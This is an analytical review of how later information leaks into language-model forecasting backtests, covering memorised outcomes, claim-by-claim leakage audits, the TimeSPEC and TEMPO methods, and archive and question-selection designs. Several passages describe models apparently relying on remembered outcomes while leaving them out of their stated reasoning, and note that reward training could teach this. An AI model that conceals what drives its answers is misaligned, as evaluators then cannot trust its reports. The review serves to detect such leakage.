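Chi and colleagues compared each model's accuracy on 120 questions, without search, with its accuracy after removing the questions that had opened before its cutoff. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 69.2% to 52.7%. They didn't ask the models to forget anything. Readers can also use the published figures to calculate each model's accuracy on the removed questions.

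| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Correct on removed questions | Correct on remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 54 of 65 (83.1%) | 29 of 55 (52.7%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2025 | 41 of 52 (78.8%) | 37 of 68 (54.4%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | May 2025 | 36 of 52 (69.2%) | 36 of 68 (52.9%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | 9 of 12 (75.0%) | 72 of 108 (66.7%) |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 1 of 2 | 63 of 118 (53.4%) |

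The pattern looks like memory, and for GPT-5.4 it is too large to be luck. But the removed questions are older than the rest and may have been easier. Gemini 3 Pro's results are weak evidence for this. Its 108 remaining questions include all 55 of GPT-5.4's, plus 53 that opened between the two models' cutoffs. If Gemini, like GPT-5.4, got only 29 of the 55 right, it got 43 of the other 53 right (81%), even though they opened after its cutoff.

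GPT-4o's results suggest otherwise. It got 64 of the 120 questions right. To match GPT-5.4's 54 on the older 65, it would have had to get just 10 of the newer 55 right, so the older questions can't have been easy for every model. GPT-4o is a weaker model, though, so its results aren't conclusive. Publishing every model's separate scores on the newer 55 and older 65 questions would settle the matter.

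The filter also removes more than remembered outcomes. Most questions in the full benchmark resolved between December 2025 and February 2026, after GPT-5.4's cutoff. For some of the 65 questions, the model could have read early news about the event but not the result. The 16.4-point drop is best read as the combined effect of remembered outcomes, remembered background and a change in difficulty.

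### Asking for the outcome with only a date

These comparisons don't show which individual forecasts depended on memory. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, developed a measure for single forecasts and applied it to share prices. Llama 3.3 70B read a headline about a company and rated the news as good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the share price. One headline, from 28 July 2020, reported that Kodak's share price had tripled because of a loan to make drug ingredients. The shares rose steeply again the next day, which newspapers covered widely, so the model might rate the headline "good" because it learned about the later rise in training.

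In a separate prompt with no headline, Gao and colleagues asked whether Kodak's closing price went up or down on 29 July 2020. The model had to answer "up", "down" or "unknown" from memory alone. They read off the probability it gave each word and defined its lookahead propensity as

LAP = P(up) + P(down)

If the model gives 0.90 to "up", 0.05 to "down" and 0.05 to "unknown", the LAP is 0.95. (The paper's first version, from December 2025, measured how familiar the prompt's wording was to the model. The date-only query comes from a later revision.)

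They then tested whether the headline judgements predicted returns better when LAP was high. For 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023, they estimated

next-day return (%) = 0.141 × judgement + 0.024 × LAP + 0.162 × judgement × LAP

plus adjustments for the company and the date. Where the model recalled nothing, a "good" headline predicted a return 0.141 percentage points higher than a neutral one. Where LAP was 1, the difference was 0.141 + 0.162 = 0.303 points, more than twice as large. At the average LAP of 0.414 it was 0.208, so about a third of the model's apparent predictive power was associated with recall.

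LAP measures how readily the model presents an answer as recalled, not whether the answer is correct. A confident answer of "up" predicted a return only about 0.5 points higher than a confident "down". The published spread of returns implies that average returns on rising and falling days differed by at least 1.7 points, so many confident answers must have been wrong.

The judgements may also have worked better at high LAP because the average LAP peaked in 2020, when markets were volatile and headlines may have moved prices more than usual. The adjustment for dates removes differences in average returns between days, but not differences in how strongly prices respond to news. Allowing the effect of a headline to vary by year would test this explanation.

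Llama's cutoff is December 2023, and its LAP fell almost to zero for every headline from 2024. This is good evidence that the query detects something learned in training. The headline judgements still predicted returns in 2024, by 0.436 points per step, so the model has some skill that doesn't depend on remembered outcomes. Gao and colleagues also report that the link between recall and predictive power was no longer statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that the link disappeared, because LAP barely varied in 2024 and the test was unlikely to detect a link even if one existed.

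Recall also varies with the task. When the same model predicted companies' investment from their earnings calls, LAP exceeded 0.5 in only 2.1% of cases, though its predictions were again better where LAP was higher. Low recall of one kind of outcome therefore doesn't imply low recall of another.

The method should transfer to yes/no questions. For Calder, a tester could ask whether a strike began at the port in March 2026, provide no articles, and allow "yes", "no" or "unknown". A high combined probability for "yes" and "no" would be a warning sign that the model had learned the outcome, regardless of what was in the trace. A low one would be weaker evidence that it had not, because the query detects only memories that show up in the model's answer. A model could answer "unknown" and still put the chance of a strike ten percentage points higher than it would have if its training data had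 not covered the strike.

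## Can leaked information be found by checking the reasoning claim by claim?

An auditor can look for leaked information by checking whether each fact in a model's reasoning was public on the forecast date. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie split a model's rationale into single claims, find when each became knowable, and weight each by how much it contributed to the prediction. The leakage rate is the share of the total weight on claims that became knowable after the forecast date.

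### When did a claim become knowable?

The forecasting model is prompted to list its facts, with the date each first became public. It then writes a paragraph of reasoning that cites those facts and adds no others, and gives its forecast. The listed facts are the claims to check.

The relevant date for a claim is when people could first have verified it, which may differ from any date the claim mentions. For example, a basketball player's scoring average for the 2018–19 season could first be verified in April 2019, when the season's statistics were final.

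The method sorts claims into nine categories. Definitions and stable facts, such as the number of Supreme Court justices, count as clean without a search. The outcome and its consequences always count as leaked. These categories cover 30% to 50% of claims. For the rest, a language model judges whether the stated date is plausible, and a web search settles the doubtful cases. The method treats a vague date as the latest day it could mean, so "2023" becomes 31 December 2023. This catches more leaks but causes false alarms. In a Calder forecast made on 1 March, the claim that talks took place "in the first quarter of 2026" would count as leaked because the quarter ends on 31 March, even if the model had read it in a January newspaper.

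In one example, Qwen3.5-35B had to forecast from 1 September 2018 whether Elon Musk would face sanctions for his tweet about buying out Tesla. Three of the seven claims it listed concerned his settlement with the US securities regulator. The model dated these to late August, but the date check moved them to 29 September, after the forecast date. A fourth claim stated that he had to pay a $20 million fine, which answers the question. A reader who trusted the model's own dates would have missed most of the leaked information.

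In the same example, the method misclassified the other three claims, including Musk's tweet and the regulator's investigation, as timeless definitions, so it accepted them without checking their dates. These events did happen before the cutoff, but the same error with a later event would hide a leak.

### Weighting the claims

A rationale may list ten facts of which only two affect the forecast. To estimate each claim's contribution, Zhang, Chen and Stadie run the forecasting model again with only some of the claims. Let v(S) be the prediction score when the model sees the set of claims S, measured from its score with no claims. The Shapley value of claim i, a measure from game theory, is

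φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i added) − v(S)]

where n is the number of claims and the sum covers every set S of the other claims. This is the average amount that claim i adds to the score over all the orders in which the claims could arrive.

Suppose a rationale for the Calder strike contains two claims. The clean claim is that union members voted 84% in favour of a strike in a ballot on 12 February. The leaked claim is that the mediator resigned on 8 March, a week after the forecast date. The model forecasts 50% with neither claim, 70% with only the resignation, 60% with only the ballot and 74% with both. Subtracting the 50% forecast from each gives scores of 0, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.24.

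| Order of arrival | Added by the leaked claim | Added by the clean claim |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked claim first | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Clean claim first | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.17 | 0.07 |

The leakage rate is

Σ |φᵢ| ℓᵢ / Σ |φᵢ|

where ℓᵢ is 1 for a leaked claim and 0 for a clean one. Here it is 0.17/0.24, or 71%, although only half of the claims leaked. The formula uses absolute values because claims can push in opposite directions. If the clean claim had a Shapley value of −0.07, the rate would still be 71%, whereas dividing 0.17 by the net change of 0.10 would give a meaningless 170%.

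Shapley values also give credit to overlapping evidence, which removing one item at a time can miss. If two claims both report the ballot, and the score rises by 0.20 whether one or both are included, each claim gets a Shapley value of 0.10.

The leakage rate is a share, so it doesn't show how far the claims moved the forecast. If every score in the Calder example were a tenth as large, the claims would move the forecast by only 2.4 percentage points, but the rate would still be 71%. In the Musk example, 57% of the claims leaked, but the rate was 46.2% because the leaked claims had less weight on average than the clean ones.

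An exact calculation requires a score for every possible set of claims, which means 256 sets for eight claims and 32,768 for fifteen. Zhang, Chen and Stadie calculate exact values for up to eight claims. For longer rationales, they sample up to 1,200 sets, pairing each with the set of claims it leaves out. They then fit a regression that predicts the score based on which claims are present, and require the claims' values to add up to the total change in the score. With fifteen claims, sampling takes less than 4% of the runs an exact calculation would need.

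### Filtering claims before the forecast

An auditor who can identify leaked claims can also remove them. TimeSPEC, a system from the same paper, does this in five phases:

1. A generator searches the web with a date filter and writes a draft forecast with its list of claims.
2. A supervisor dates each claim and flags the leaked ones.
3. If it flags any, a regenerator writes a new rationale without them, using the validated claims and new searches.
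4. A second supervisor checks the new rationale and discards any claims that still leak.
5. An aggregator makes the final forecast from the validated claims of both rounds.

Zhang, Chen and Stadie tested TimeSPEC with three models on 2,769 forecasting questions. On Qwen3.5-35B, date-filtered search raised accuracy but increased the leakage rate from 5.2% to 13.1%. Claim checking cut the rate to 1.8% but lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points.

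That small drop in accuracy has two possible explanations. The leaked claims may have had little effect on accuracy, or they may have mattered and the model still used what it knew after TimeSPEC removed them from the rationale. The leakage rate can't distinguish these explanations.

The results are easier to interpret for the 827 questions whose outcomes no model could have memorised. Leakage rates with date-filtered search were still 16.7% to 18.5% on these questions. Apart from false alarms, the later information must have come from the search results, probably by the same routes that El Lahib and colleagues documented. Claim checking is most useful for this kind of leakage, because a model is unlikely to conceal a fact it has just read in an article that the search presented as legitimate.

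### Stocks, salaries and court cases

Zhang, Chen and Stadie also chose three tasks that should differ in how much later knowledge helps. In the first, Qwen3.5-35B ranked five companies by their share returns from December 2019 to June 2020, a period dominated by a pandemic nobody could have known about at the start. In the second, it predicted basketball players' salaries, and in the third, the outcomes of US court cases. The table shows leakage rates on 100 stock questions, 137 salaries and 100 court cases. All four methods told the model to use only information from before the cutoff.

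| Method | Stocks | Salaries | Court cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 26.0% | 58.5% | 11.7% |
| Instruction and claim checking | 10.2% | 11.3% | 5.6% |
| Instruction and date-filtered search | 73.3% | 61.7% | 32.5% |
| TimeSPEC (search and claim checking) | 12.2% | 12.8% | 5.9% |

When searches were filtered by date but claims were not checked, the most influential claim came from after the cutoff in 80% of the stock rationales and 75% of the salary rationales.

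Part of the reported improvement from claim checking comes from how it is measured. The supervisor and the audit that later scores the rationale use the same prompt to classify and date claims. The audit is therefore likely to miss any leaked claim that the supervisor missed, and the reported leakage rate will be too low. A fairer test would use a different model, or people, to date the remaining claims.

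The audit can also count an invented claim as leaked information. In one of the court cases, Joyce Hargress had appealed against a refusal of disability benefits. With only the instruction, the model gave her no chance of winning, and all five of its claims described a ruling against her, so the leakage rate was 100%. Zhang, Chen and Stadie call this recall of the known outcome. But the rationale dated the ruling to 11 January 2018, and the court ruled on 27 February. The model may have remembered the result and got the date wrong, or guessed that the appeal would fail and made up a ruling to match. Either would count as leakage, because the prompt for the date check excludes any assessment of whether claims are true.

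### What a low leakage rate can hide

In an earlier version of the paper, Zhang, Chen and Stadie ran the stock task on Claude Sonnet 4, and their first two results differed.

| Method | Leakage rate | Average rank correlation with actual returns |
|---|---|---|
| No date restriction | 17.1% | 0.543 |
| Instruction to use only earlier information | 3.4% | 0.523 |
| TimeSPEC | 0.1% | 0.167 |

The instruction removed four-fifths of the measured leakage, but the rankings were almost as good as before. If the leakage rate had measured what made the rankings good, they should have become much worse. TimeSPEC's low correlation suggests that earlier evidence alone wasn't enough to produce a correlation of 0.52, although TimeSPEC may also have used that evidence poorly. Most likely, the model kept using what it knew about the pandemic but mostly stopped mentioning it. Li and colleagues also found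 clean traces alongside suspiciously good forecasts.

A low leakage rate can therefore mean either that the model used no later information or that it used some without reporting it. The audit can't distinguish these cases because it can't test whether the trace is faithful.

The weights don't solve this problem, because they measure how the claims change a model's forecast when a new prompt includes them, not what moved the original forecast. Memory can affect the new runs too. Their printed prompts contain the question and the selected claims, but no cutoff date and no instruction to ignore other knowledge. Suppose the model's training data included the strike, and from memory it forecasts 90% with no claims, then 94% with the ballot and the record of past votes. The Shapley values divide up only the last four points. Both claims are clean, so the leakage rate is zero, even though memory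 accounts for most of the forecast's distance from 50%.

Publishing the forecast a model makes with no claims would make leaked information visible. A model that gives 90% for an uncertain event before it sees any evidence probably already knows something about the outcome. Comparing the original forecast with the one the model makes from its full list of claims would also help. If the original was 95% and the claims lead to only 74%, something missing from the list may account for the 21-point difference.

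Leaked outcomes can also affect forecasts that come with no written reasoning. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) trained two copies of an open Qwen model on almost identical text. Both copies saw the same news-style documents about forecasting questions, except that one copy's documents stated the outcomes. The researchers read each forecast directly from the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No", so a claim-by-claim audit would have had no reasoning to check. The copy that had seen the outcomes did no better than the other on questions for which it had seen no such document. Its advantage grew with the number of documents per question, reaching 0.063 in Brier score at 64 documents.

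Zhang and Stadie also show why a faint memory of the outcome is enough to distort a score. In their model, leaked information moves the honest forecast a fraction w of the way towards the outcome, which reduces the Brier score by a fraction w(2 − w). Suppose the honest forecast for the Calder strike is 60% and the strike happens. If w is one half, the forecast rises to 80% and its Brier score falls from 0.16 to 0.04, which is 75% of the improvement that perfect memory would bring. This could happen without any leaked claim appearing in the rationale.

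### Does TimeSPEC's last step exclude memory?

TimeSPEC makes its final forecast from validated claims only, but leaked information could still affect that forecast. The aggregator is the same model that wrote the draft, and its prompt instructs it to use "ONLY this evidence". Similar instructions to ignore information from training have failed in other tests. The supervisor can control which facts the aggregator reads, but not how information from training affects the weight it gives each fact. Zhang, Chen and Stadie acknowledge that the knowledge remains in the model and describe it as "blocked" rather than "removed". Their tests show that it is kept out of the rationale, but don't show whether it still affects the forecast.

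One of the stock questions compares Moderna with four other healthcare companies. Moderna had the best return because of its Covid vaccine. TimeSPEC's rationale had a leakage rate of 0%, but it ranked Moderna first, citing the recovery in its share price during 2019. Zhang, Chen and Stadie present this as an inference an analyst could legitimately have made at the time. They may be right, since a random ranking would also put Moderna first one time in five. But a model using information about the vaccine from its training could have produced the same ranking and justification. TimeSPEC ranked Dexcom, the second-best performer, fourth, so it was not simply copying the actual order from its training data. A useful test would be to replace the company names with letters. If the aggregator no longer ranked Moderna first on the same evidence, its original ranking probably depended on what it had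 learned about the company in training.

Predictions of the basketball player Kevin Durant's salary provide some evidence that the last step can keep memory out of the forecast. He signed for an average of $41.06 million a year. TimeSPEC predicted $29.5 million, while the other methods predicted between $41.0 million and $41.08 million. A model still using its memory of the contract would probably have come closer than TimeSPEC did.

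This error, which Zhang, Chen and Stadie call honest, could have been avoided without using later information. The instruction-only rationale included a clean claim that the maximum salary for a player of Durant's experience was about $39.9 million. A forecaster who knew this rule could have come within 3% of the actual figure. The drop in accuracy after claim checking therefore reflects the loss of legitimate evidence as well as leaked information, so it doesn't measure how much leakage had inflated the original score.

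As a final step after the aggregator, TimeSPEC also deletes any remaining post-cutoff claims from the evidence list. Unless the system then makes a new forecast, those claims still affect the forecast even though they no longer appear in the list.

### Training a model to list only clean claims

*TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) uses the claim check as a training target. The model writes several answers to each question. If any of them contains a leaked claim, each answer's reward is exp(−0.5 × number of leaked claims in that answer), which is 1 for an answer with no leaks and 0.61 for an answer with one. If none of them does, the reward depends mainly on the accuracy of the forecast. On the same three kinds of task, this training reduced the share of leaked claims from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%.

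The training questions had all resolved before the models' knowledge cutoffs, so the models may have known the answers. If two responses list the same facts, none of them leaked, but one also relies on memory to reach the right result, that response will get the higher reward. The training could therefore teach a model to use what it remembers without reporting it, which a claim-by-claim check can't detect.

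Zhang and Stadie interpret the results as real forecasting skill, because the trained models did better on the earlier questions than the untrained models did on questions from after February 2026, whose answers neither could know. On stocks, the smaller trained model scored 0.625 on the earlier questions, and the untrained model scored 0.476 on the later ones, where 0.5 is chance. But the trained models could also have scored higher because they remembered answers without saying so in their reasoning, or because the earlier questions were easier. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, four of five leading models did better relative to the human crowd on the older half of a set of questions, even though every question had resolved after the models' cutoffs.

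Measured leakage also depends heavily on the details of the search and the check. For date-filtered search on the stock task with Qwen3.5-35B, Zhang and Stadie report that 6.8% of claims leaked. The table above gives a weighted rate of 73.3% for what appear to be the same 100 questions. Weighting can't explain the difference, because about 73% of the five most influential claims in each rationale leaked even when all were counted equally. The roughly tenfold difference between the two pipelines' results makes a rate of 2% after training hard to interpret.

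Testing the trained models on the questions from after February 2026 would be more informative than any count of leaked claims. If training taught them to reason better from earlier evidence, they should still outperform the untrained models on those questions. The advantage should disappear if they learned instead to use remembered outcomes without mentioning them.

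## Which evaluation designs keep later information out?

Later information can enter a backtest through the text of retrieved pages, their search engine ranking, the model's memory of its training text, and the choice of questions. Testing on events that haven't happened yet prevents all four kinds of leakage. Other designs prevent only some of them but give results sooner.

| Design | Text of pages | Search ranking | Training memory | Choice of questions | Main cost |
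|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live test on unresolved questions | Clean | Clean | Clean | Clean | Results take weeks or months, and nobody can repeat the test |
| Pages saved before the outcome, ranked by a live search engine | Clean | Can leak | Clean only for models with earlier cutoffs | Clean if written in advance | Researchers must save the pages in time, and newer models need a new set |
| Stored articles behind a date rule | Clean if the dates are right | Depends on the search method | Clean only for models with earlier cutoffs | Depends on how researchers chose them | Agents can find only what researchers collected |
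| News dated by when a crawler saved it, ranked without later data | Clean | Clean | Clean only for models with earlier cutoffs | Depends on how researchers chose them | Pages that the crawler reached late or never are missing |
| Model trained only on older text | Not addressed | Not addressed | Clean if the training text is dated correctly | Not addressed | Much weaker models |

### Testing on events that haven't happened

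In a live test, forecasters submit their probabilities before anyone knows the outcomes, so no page, search ranking or training text can reveal them. ForecastBench works this way, and so does Prophet Arena, the benchmark that Yang and colleagues used. *FutureX* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) runs live tests of agents that have to gather and interpret large amounts of information themselves. A model in a live test may still be able to copy a market price, but traders set that price without knowing the outcome either.

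Live tournaments are slow to give feedback, as FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) describes. A developer who changes a forecasting agent's prompt today has to wait months to learn whether the change helped. By then the news, the questions and the competing systems have all changed, and nobody can rerun last quarter's test with the old prompt. ForecastBench adjusts its scores for question difficulty, which makes different periods easier to compare but can't recreate the web as it was at the time.

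A live season also has only a few hundred questions. FutureSearch compared its own system with single models on 1,810 resolved questions and measured a score lead of 0.010 over the best one, with an interval of about ±0.003. The interval shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so 300 questions would give about ±0.007, too wide to detect a real lead of 0.005.

Live tests also make reasoning traces difficult to study. To find out whether the article on past strike votes affected the Calder forecast, an experimenter has to run the same prompt many times with and without the article. Once the web has changed, this is possible only if somebody saved the pages the agent read.

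### Saving the web before the outcome

A frozen archive of web pages makes a test repeatable. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) gives each of several hundred resolved questions an offline collection of tens of thousands of pages. The researchers saved the pages when they created the question, so the text can't include anything that happened later. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes a second edition with 1,417 questions, each with about 10,100 saved pages. The questions were asked in October 2025 and resolved by the end of the year. An agent can research one in five or six minutes, at a cost of $0.14 to $0.55, and get its score immediately.

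FutureSearch, which runs the benchmark, says each forecast on the third edition cost about $1 with a leading model. That edition had 1,907 questions at the time, so one pass cost about $2,000 and took hours instead of months. The company reports that systems rank similarly on archived and live questions. It still uses live tournaments as the final check, because a team that keeps testing against the same benchmark can overfit to it.

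Agents search the saved pages with a tool called RetroSearch. According to FutureSearch (2026), it sends each query to a live Google search service, drops every result it has no saved copy of, and writes new snippets for the rest. Because the ranking is current, later events can affect which saved pages appear near the top. The number of results left could also be a clue to the outcome. If the Calder strike had gone ahead, a live search for it would return mostly reports of the strike. RetroSearch would drop them all, and the agent would see fewer results than if the dispute had ended quietly.

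The second edition allows a rough check on how much this matters. Liptay and colleagues had four models forecast with RetroSearch, then from fixed summaries of live-web research, apparently gathered while the questions were still open. If present-day rankings revealed much about the outcomes, all four models should have done better with RetroSearch. Claude Opus 4.6 did, with a Brier score of 0.131 against 0.153, but GPT-5.4 improved by only 0.005, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 were each 0.002 worse. A large leak through ranking therefore seems unlikely, but a small one may have been hidden if the summaries contained better research than some of the models did themselves.

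Researchers can avoid the problem by ranking the archived pages without live search. Wang and colleagues use BM25, a formula that scores a page by how often it contains the words in the query, giving rare words more weight. They use documents saved before the forecast date to calculate how rare each word is, so later events can't affect the ranking. The same query also always returns the same results. In *FutureSim*, Goel and colleagues also let agents browse the raw articles in folders sorted by date.

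### What counts as an article's date?

WORLDREASONER puts a filter called the Temporal Gateway in front of its stored articles. If τ(a) is the timestamp of article a, the agent can see the article only if

τ(a) < simulated forecast date

The gateway evidently blocks a lot of later information. Chi and colleagues found that agents that searched through it and drew a causal graph answered 64.4% of questions correctly, compared with 88.8% for agents using the live web, where outcomes were already public. But the rule depends on accurate timestamps.

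Suppose someone backtests a question about who will be the next chair of the Calder port authority, with a forecast date of 1 May. On 10 March, a local paper published an article about the candidates. On 12 June, the paper added a line to the article reporting that Hale had got the job, and on 3 July a crawler saved the page. The table shows what a forecaster would see under different rules.

| Dating rule | Date used | Admitted? | What the forecaster reads |
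|---|---|---|---|
| Publication date on the page | 10 March | Yes | The June version, which names Hale as chair |
| Date of the last edit | 12 June | No | Nothing |
| Date the crawler saved the page | 3 July | No | Nothing |
| The same, if the crawler had also saved the page on 11 March | 11 March | Yes | The original article about the candidates |

The rule based on edits works only if the publisher records them. If it doesn't, an edited page still appears to date from March and passes. Using the crawl date avoids this problem because a saved copy can't contain text added later.

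Lu dated a corpus of 17.4 million Common Crawl News articles by when they were crawled. The articles' own dates ranged from 1995 to 2029, although the crawl ended in September 2025. None of the 10,000 articles that Lu's forecasters retrieved had a crawl date after the cutoff. This confirms that the filter applied the cutoff correctly, but it isn't an independent search of the text for later information, so the assurance that none got through comes mainly from the dating rule.

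Filtering articles by crawl date excludes some legitimate news. An article published on 28 February but crawled on 3 March would be unavailable for a forecast made on 1 March. Lu's system also searched only the previous 60 days, so a forecaster using it couldn't have found last year's report on strikes at Calder.

Some evaluations try to cover more of the web by screening live pages. Wang and colleagues combine their archive with a live search in which a language model reads each page and withholds it if the text contains later information or its timing is unclear. This model doesn't have access to the question or the answer, whereas the filter in *Agentic Time Machine* has the answer. Wang and colleagues report that that filter withheld a legitimate forecast of an award nomination, published two days before the announcement, because the forecast matched the outcome. Removing correct forecasts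 makes a question harder than it was at the time and makes the available evidence depend on the outcome.

Wang and colleagues spent about $1,200 on screening across all their runs. When they repeated the review of 3,087 pages with more reasoning, the two reviews agreed on 95.7% of them, and the more careful one found later information in only 14 pages that the usual one had admitted. Both reviews used the same model, so they may share mistakes. A better sign that the screening works is that no forecasting model scored more than 1.5 points higher on the Brier Index with screened web pages than with the archive alone. Even that small gain could come from legitimate pages that the archive lacks.

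Screening can also introduce bias if it removes whole pages. Paleka and colleagues point out that an article may have contained misleading information before its update. Suppose the March article had called Osei the clear favourite and the newspaper corrected it in June. Screening today's version would remove the page, so the model would not see a mistaken report that was available to forecasters on 1 May. A copy saved in March would still contain that report.

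### Training a model on dated news

Training a model on leaked articles can do lasting harm. If the model is rewarded for each correct answer, it can often earn the reward most easily by copying the name from a report of the outcome in its prompt. It may then look for an answer in every prompt. When the outcome is still unknown, the prompt contains no such report, so the model might copy whichever name the news mentions most prominently.

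The archived passages in OpenForesight, the source of Eternis-Forecaster 8B's training questions, date from at least a month before the question resolves. An article misdated by two weeks would therefore still have appeared before the outcome.

The model's accuracy was 86% to 94% when the passages in its prompt mentioned the correct answer and 26% to 33% otherwise. Although this dependence on the prompt could still look suspicious, Sarfati and colleagues consider it a good trait, because the model converges on the right candidate when the news mentions it and otherwise relies on what it learned in training.

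A passage can mention the correct answer without leaking the outcome. Suppose a forecaster in May is predicting an appointment that Hale later receives. The forecaster should read a March article that lists Hale and Osei as candidates, but a June article reporting Hale's appointment is a leak. The judge in this analysis checked whether the passages contained the answer, not whether they reported the outcome.

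Based on the published figures, leakage could have added at most about 11 percentage points to the model's accuracy. Overall accuracy was about 37%, so the passages can have mentioned the answer in only about 7% to 18% of questions. Even if every mention were a leak, accuracy on the remaining questions would be 26% to 33%. Sorting the mentions by content would give a tighter estimate. If the model is still about 90% accurate when an article only lists the right person among several candidates, it is using news well or the questions are easy, but if its high accuracy comes from articles that report an appointment, the articles' dates are wrong.

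The wording of a question can also reveal the answer. Wang and colleagues report that more than 40% of the questions selected for OpenForesight contained the answer before editing. Chandak and colleagues had a language model compare each part of a question with the true answer and replace anything revealing with text as far from the answer as possible. This could leave a weaker hint, because a model trained on thousands of edited questions might learn that an example in the answering instructions, such as "a surname, e.g. Osei", is never correct.

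The answer to one training question can also leak information about another. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that trains on a question about who won an election and then on one about who won the primaries. The first answer would help with the second question even if every article in both prompts had the right date.

### Finding or building a model that doesn't know the outcome

Restricting a model to articles published before a given date doesn't remove what it learned in training, and telling it to forget doesn't work reliably. Researchers therefore usually ask only about events after the model's knowledge cutoff, but published cutoffs can be wrong. GPT-4o's official cutoff was October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues asked it when Biden had met Xi that year, it replied that it knew of no meeting. After they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date,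 15 November. This may have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a possible visit in October. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the published cutoff or, more safely, using only events after the model's release.

Under either rule, an archive soon becomes unusable for new models. The questions in the second edition of Bench to the Future date from October 2025. By April 2026, Liptay and colleagues had reported that Claude Opus 4.7, which has a January 2026 cutoff, appeared to use later information when it answered them.

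The third edition, with forecast dates in late April and May 2026, needed closer checks because Claude Opus 5 has a cutoff in May and scored higher than any other single model. FutureSearch asked it about five events from that month, such as the winner of the Eurovision Song Contest, and it got none right. Its lead was no larger on questions that resolved soon after its cutoff, where leaked outcomes should have helped most. The comparison by date is more persuasive than the quiz because it can detect knowledge that affects the forecasts but doesn't appear in the model's answers. FutureSearch also found that the important sources in Opus 5's biggest wins predated the questions, but a model that had learned the outcomes in training could have cited the same sources.

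A model with a later cutoff may have an advantage even if it has no information about the outcomes. FutureSearch acknowledges that Opus 5 had more information about the news of spring 2026, which could have helped it choose better searches. The same uncertainty affects the test by Wang and colleagues, which used a forecast date of 1 July 2026. Claude Opus 5.5, with a June cutoff, scored highest of the eight models without retrieval. Information about nine of the 287 outcomes would be enough to explain its lead over GPT-6 Astra, but so would better information about events in May and June.

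Researchers can avoid relying on developers' cutoffs by training their own models on text from before a chosen date. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents twelve such models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens, and each round of pretraining takes about 2,000 hours of computation on A100 GPUs. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) goes up to 4 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. Its models approach the common-sense reasoning and language comprehension of Gemma-3-4B and LLaMA-7B, both small by current standards.

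Date-limited models are still far smaller than the leading models. Kimi K3, one of the open models that Wang and colleagues tested, has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token. Training a model that large again for every forecast date would be far too expensive for most researchers. Smaller date-limited models can be useful for narrower tasks such as predicting share returns from news, but researchers can't use them to find out how a leading model would reason about the Calder strike if it didn't know the outcome.

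Models trained only on text from before a cutoff date also need that text to be reliably dated. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) mentions a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that produces the phrase "Digitized by Google".

### Questions chosen with hindsight

Even if a test's articles are perfectly dated and the model has no knowledge of the outcome, its questions can make it too easy. This is the problem with asking in 2025 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and it also occurs in published datasets. Paleka and colleagues examined a dataset that included only questions resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. One question asked whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. It could be in the dataset only if the answer was yes, because nobody could confirm a no until 2036. At least 3.8% of the dataset's questions had resolved early in this way, and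 at least 10% of the questions in another dataset were trivial for a similar reason.

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues seems to have the same problem. Its rules require every question from Polymarket to have resolved by 16 September 2026, but one of the printed examples is whether GPT-6 would be released by 30 September. That question could have resolved in time only if the answer was yes. Models aren't given the rule, so they can't deduce the answer from it. But the rule includes questions that resolved "yes" early and excludes those that were still open and might later have resolved "no", which favours a model that tends to predict yes.

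Writing questions from news reports creates a different bias, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. Paleka and colleagues examined Daily Oracle, a dataset made this way, and found that even weak classifiers could use shortcuts to answer more than 80% of its yes/no questions correctly. One question, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand, was whether a body would be found inside a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset is similarly over-specific, but acknowledge that this judgment is subjective. The dataset's developers had added altered versions of some questions with the opposite answer, which balances the answers but leaves the strange details in place.

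Questions can also be missing from a dataset because of how events turned out. If a company closes in early 2025, newspapers stop writing about it, so a program that generates questions from later news is unlikely to produce one about the company's revenue that autumn. A forecaster in 2024 could reasonably have faced that question, and the correct answer would have been zero.

Choosing questions by what the available evidence shows can be just as misleading. Wang and colleagues criticise Hindcast, a backtest that keeps only those Polymarket questions for which earlier Reddit posts strongly supported the side that later won. Every post may be correctly dated, but the selection removes the cases in which the posts pointed the wrong way. A model that always predicts the side favoured on Reddit would do well on this test and worse on new questions.

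Wang and colleagues try to avoid such biases by finding upcoming events in calendars and news from before the forecast date, and by setting numerical thresholds with fixed rules. Even so, some questions in their first release were written when the outcomes were already visible. Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. In a backtest run in autumn 2026, this rule would allow a question about whether the Calder dockworkers would strike before 1 April 2026. It would exclude the same question with a 2030 deadline, even if a strike had already happened, because the answer "no" could not yet have been confirmed.
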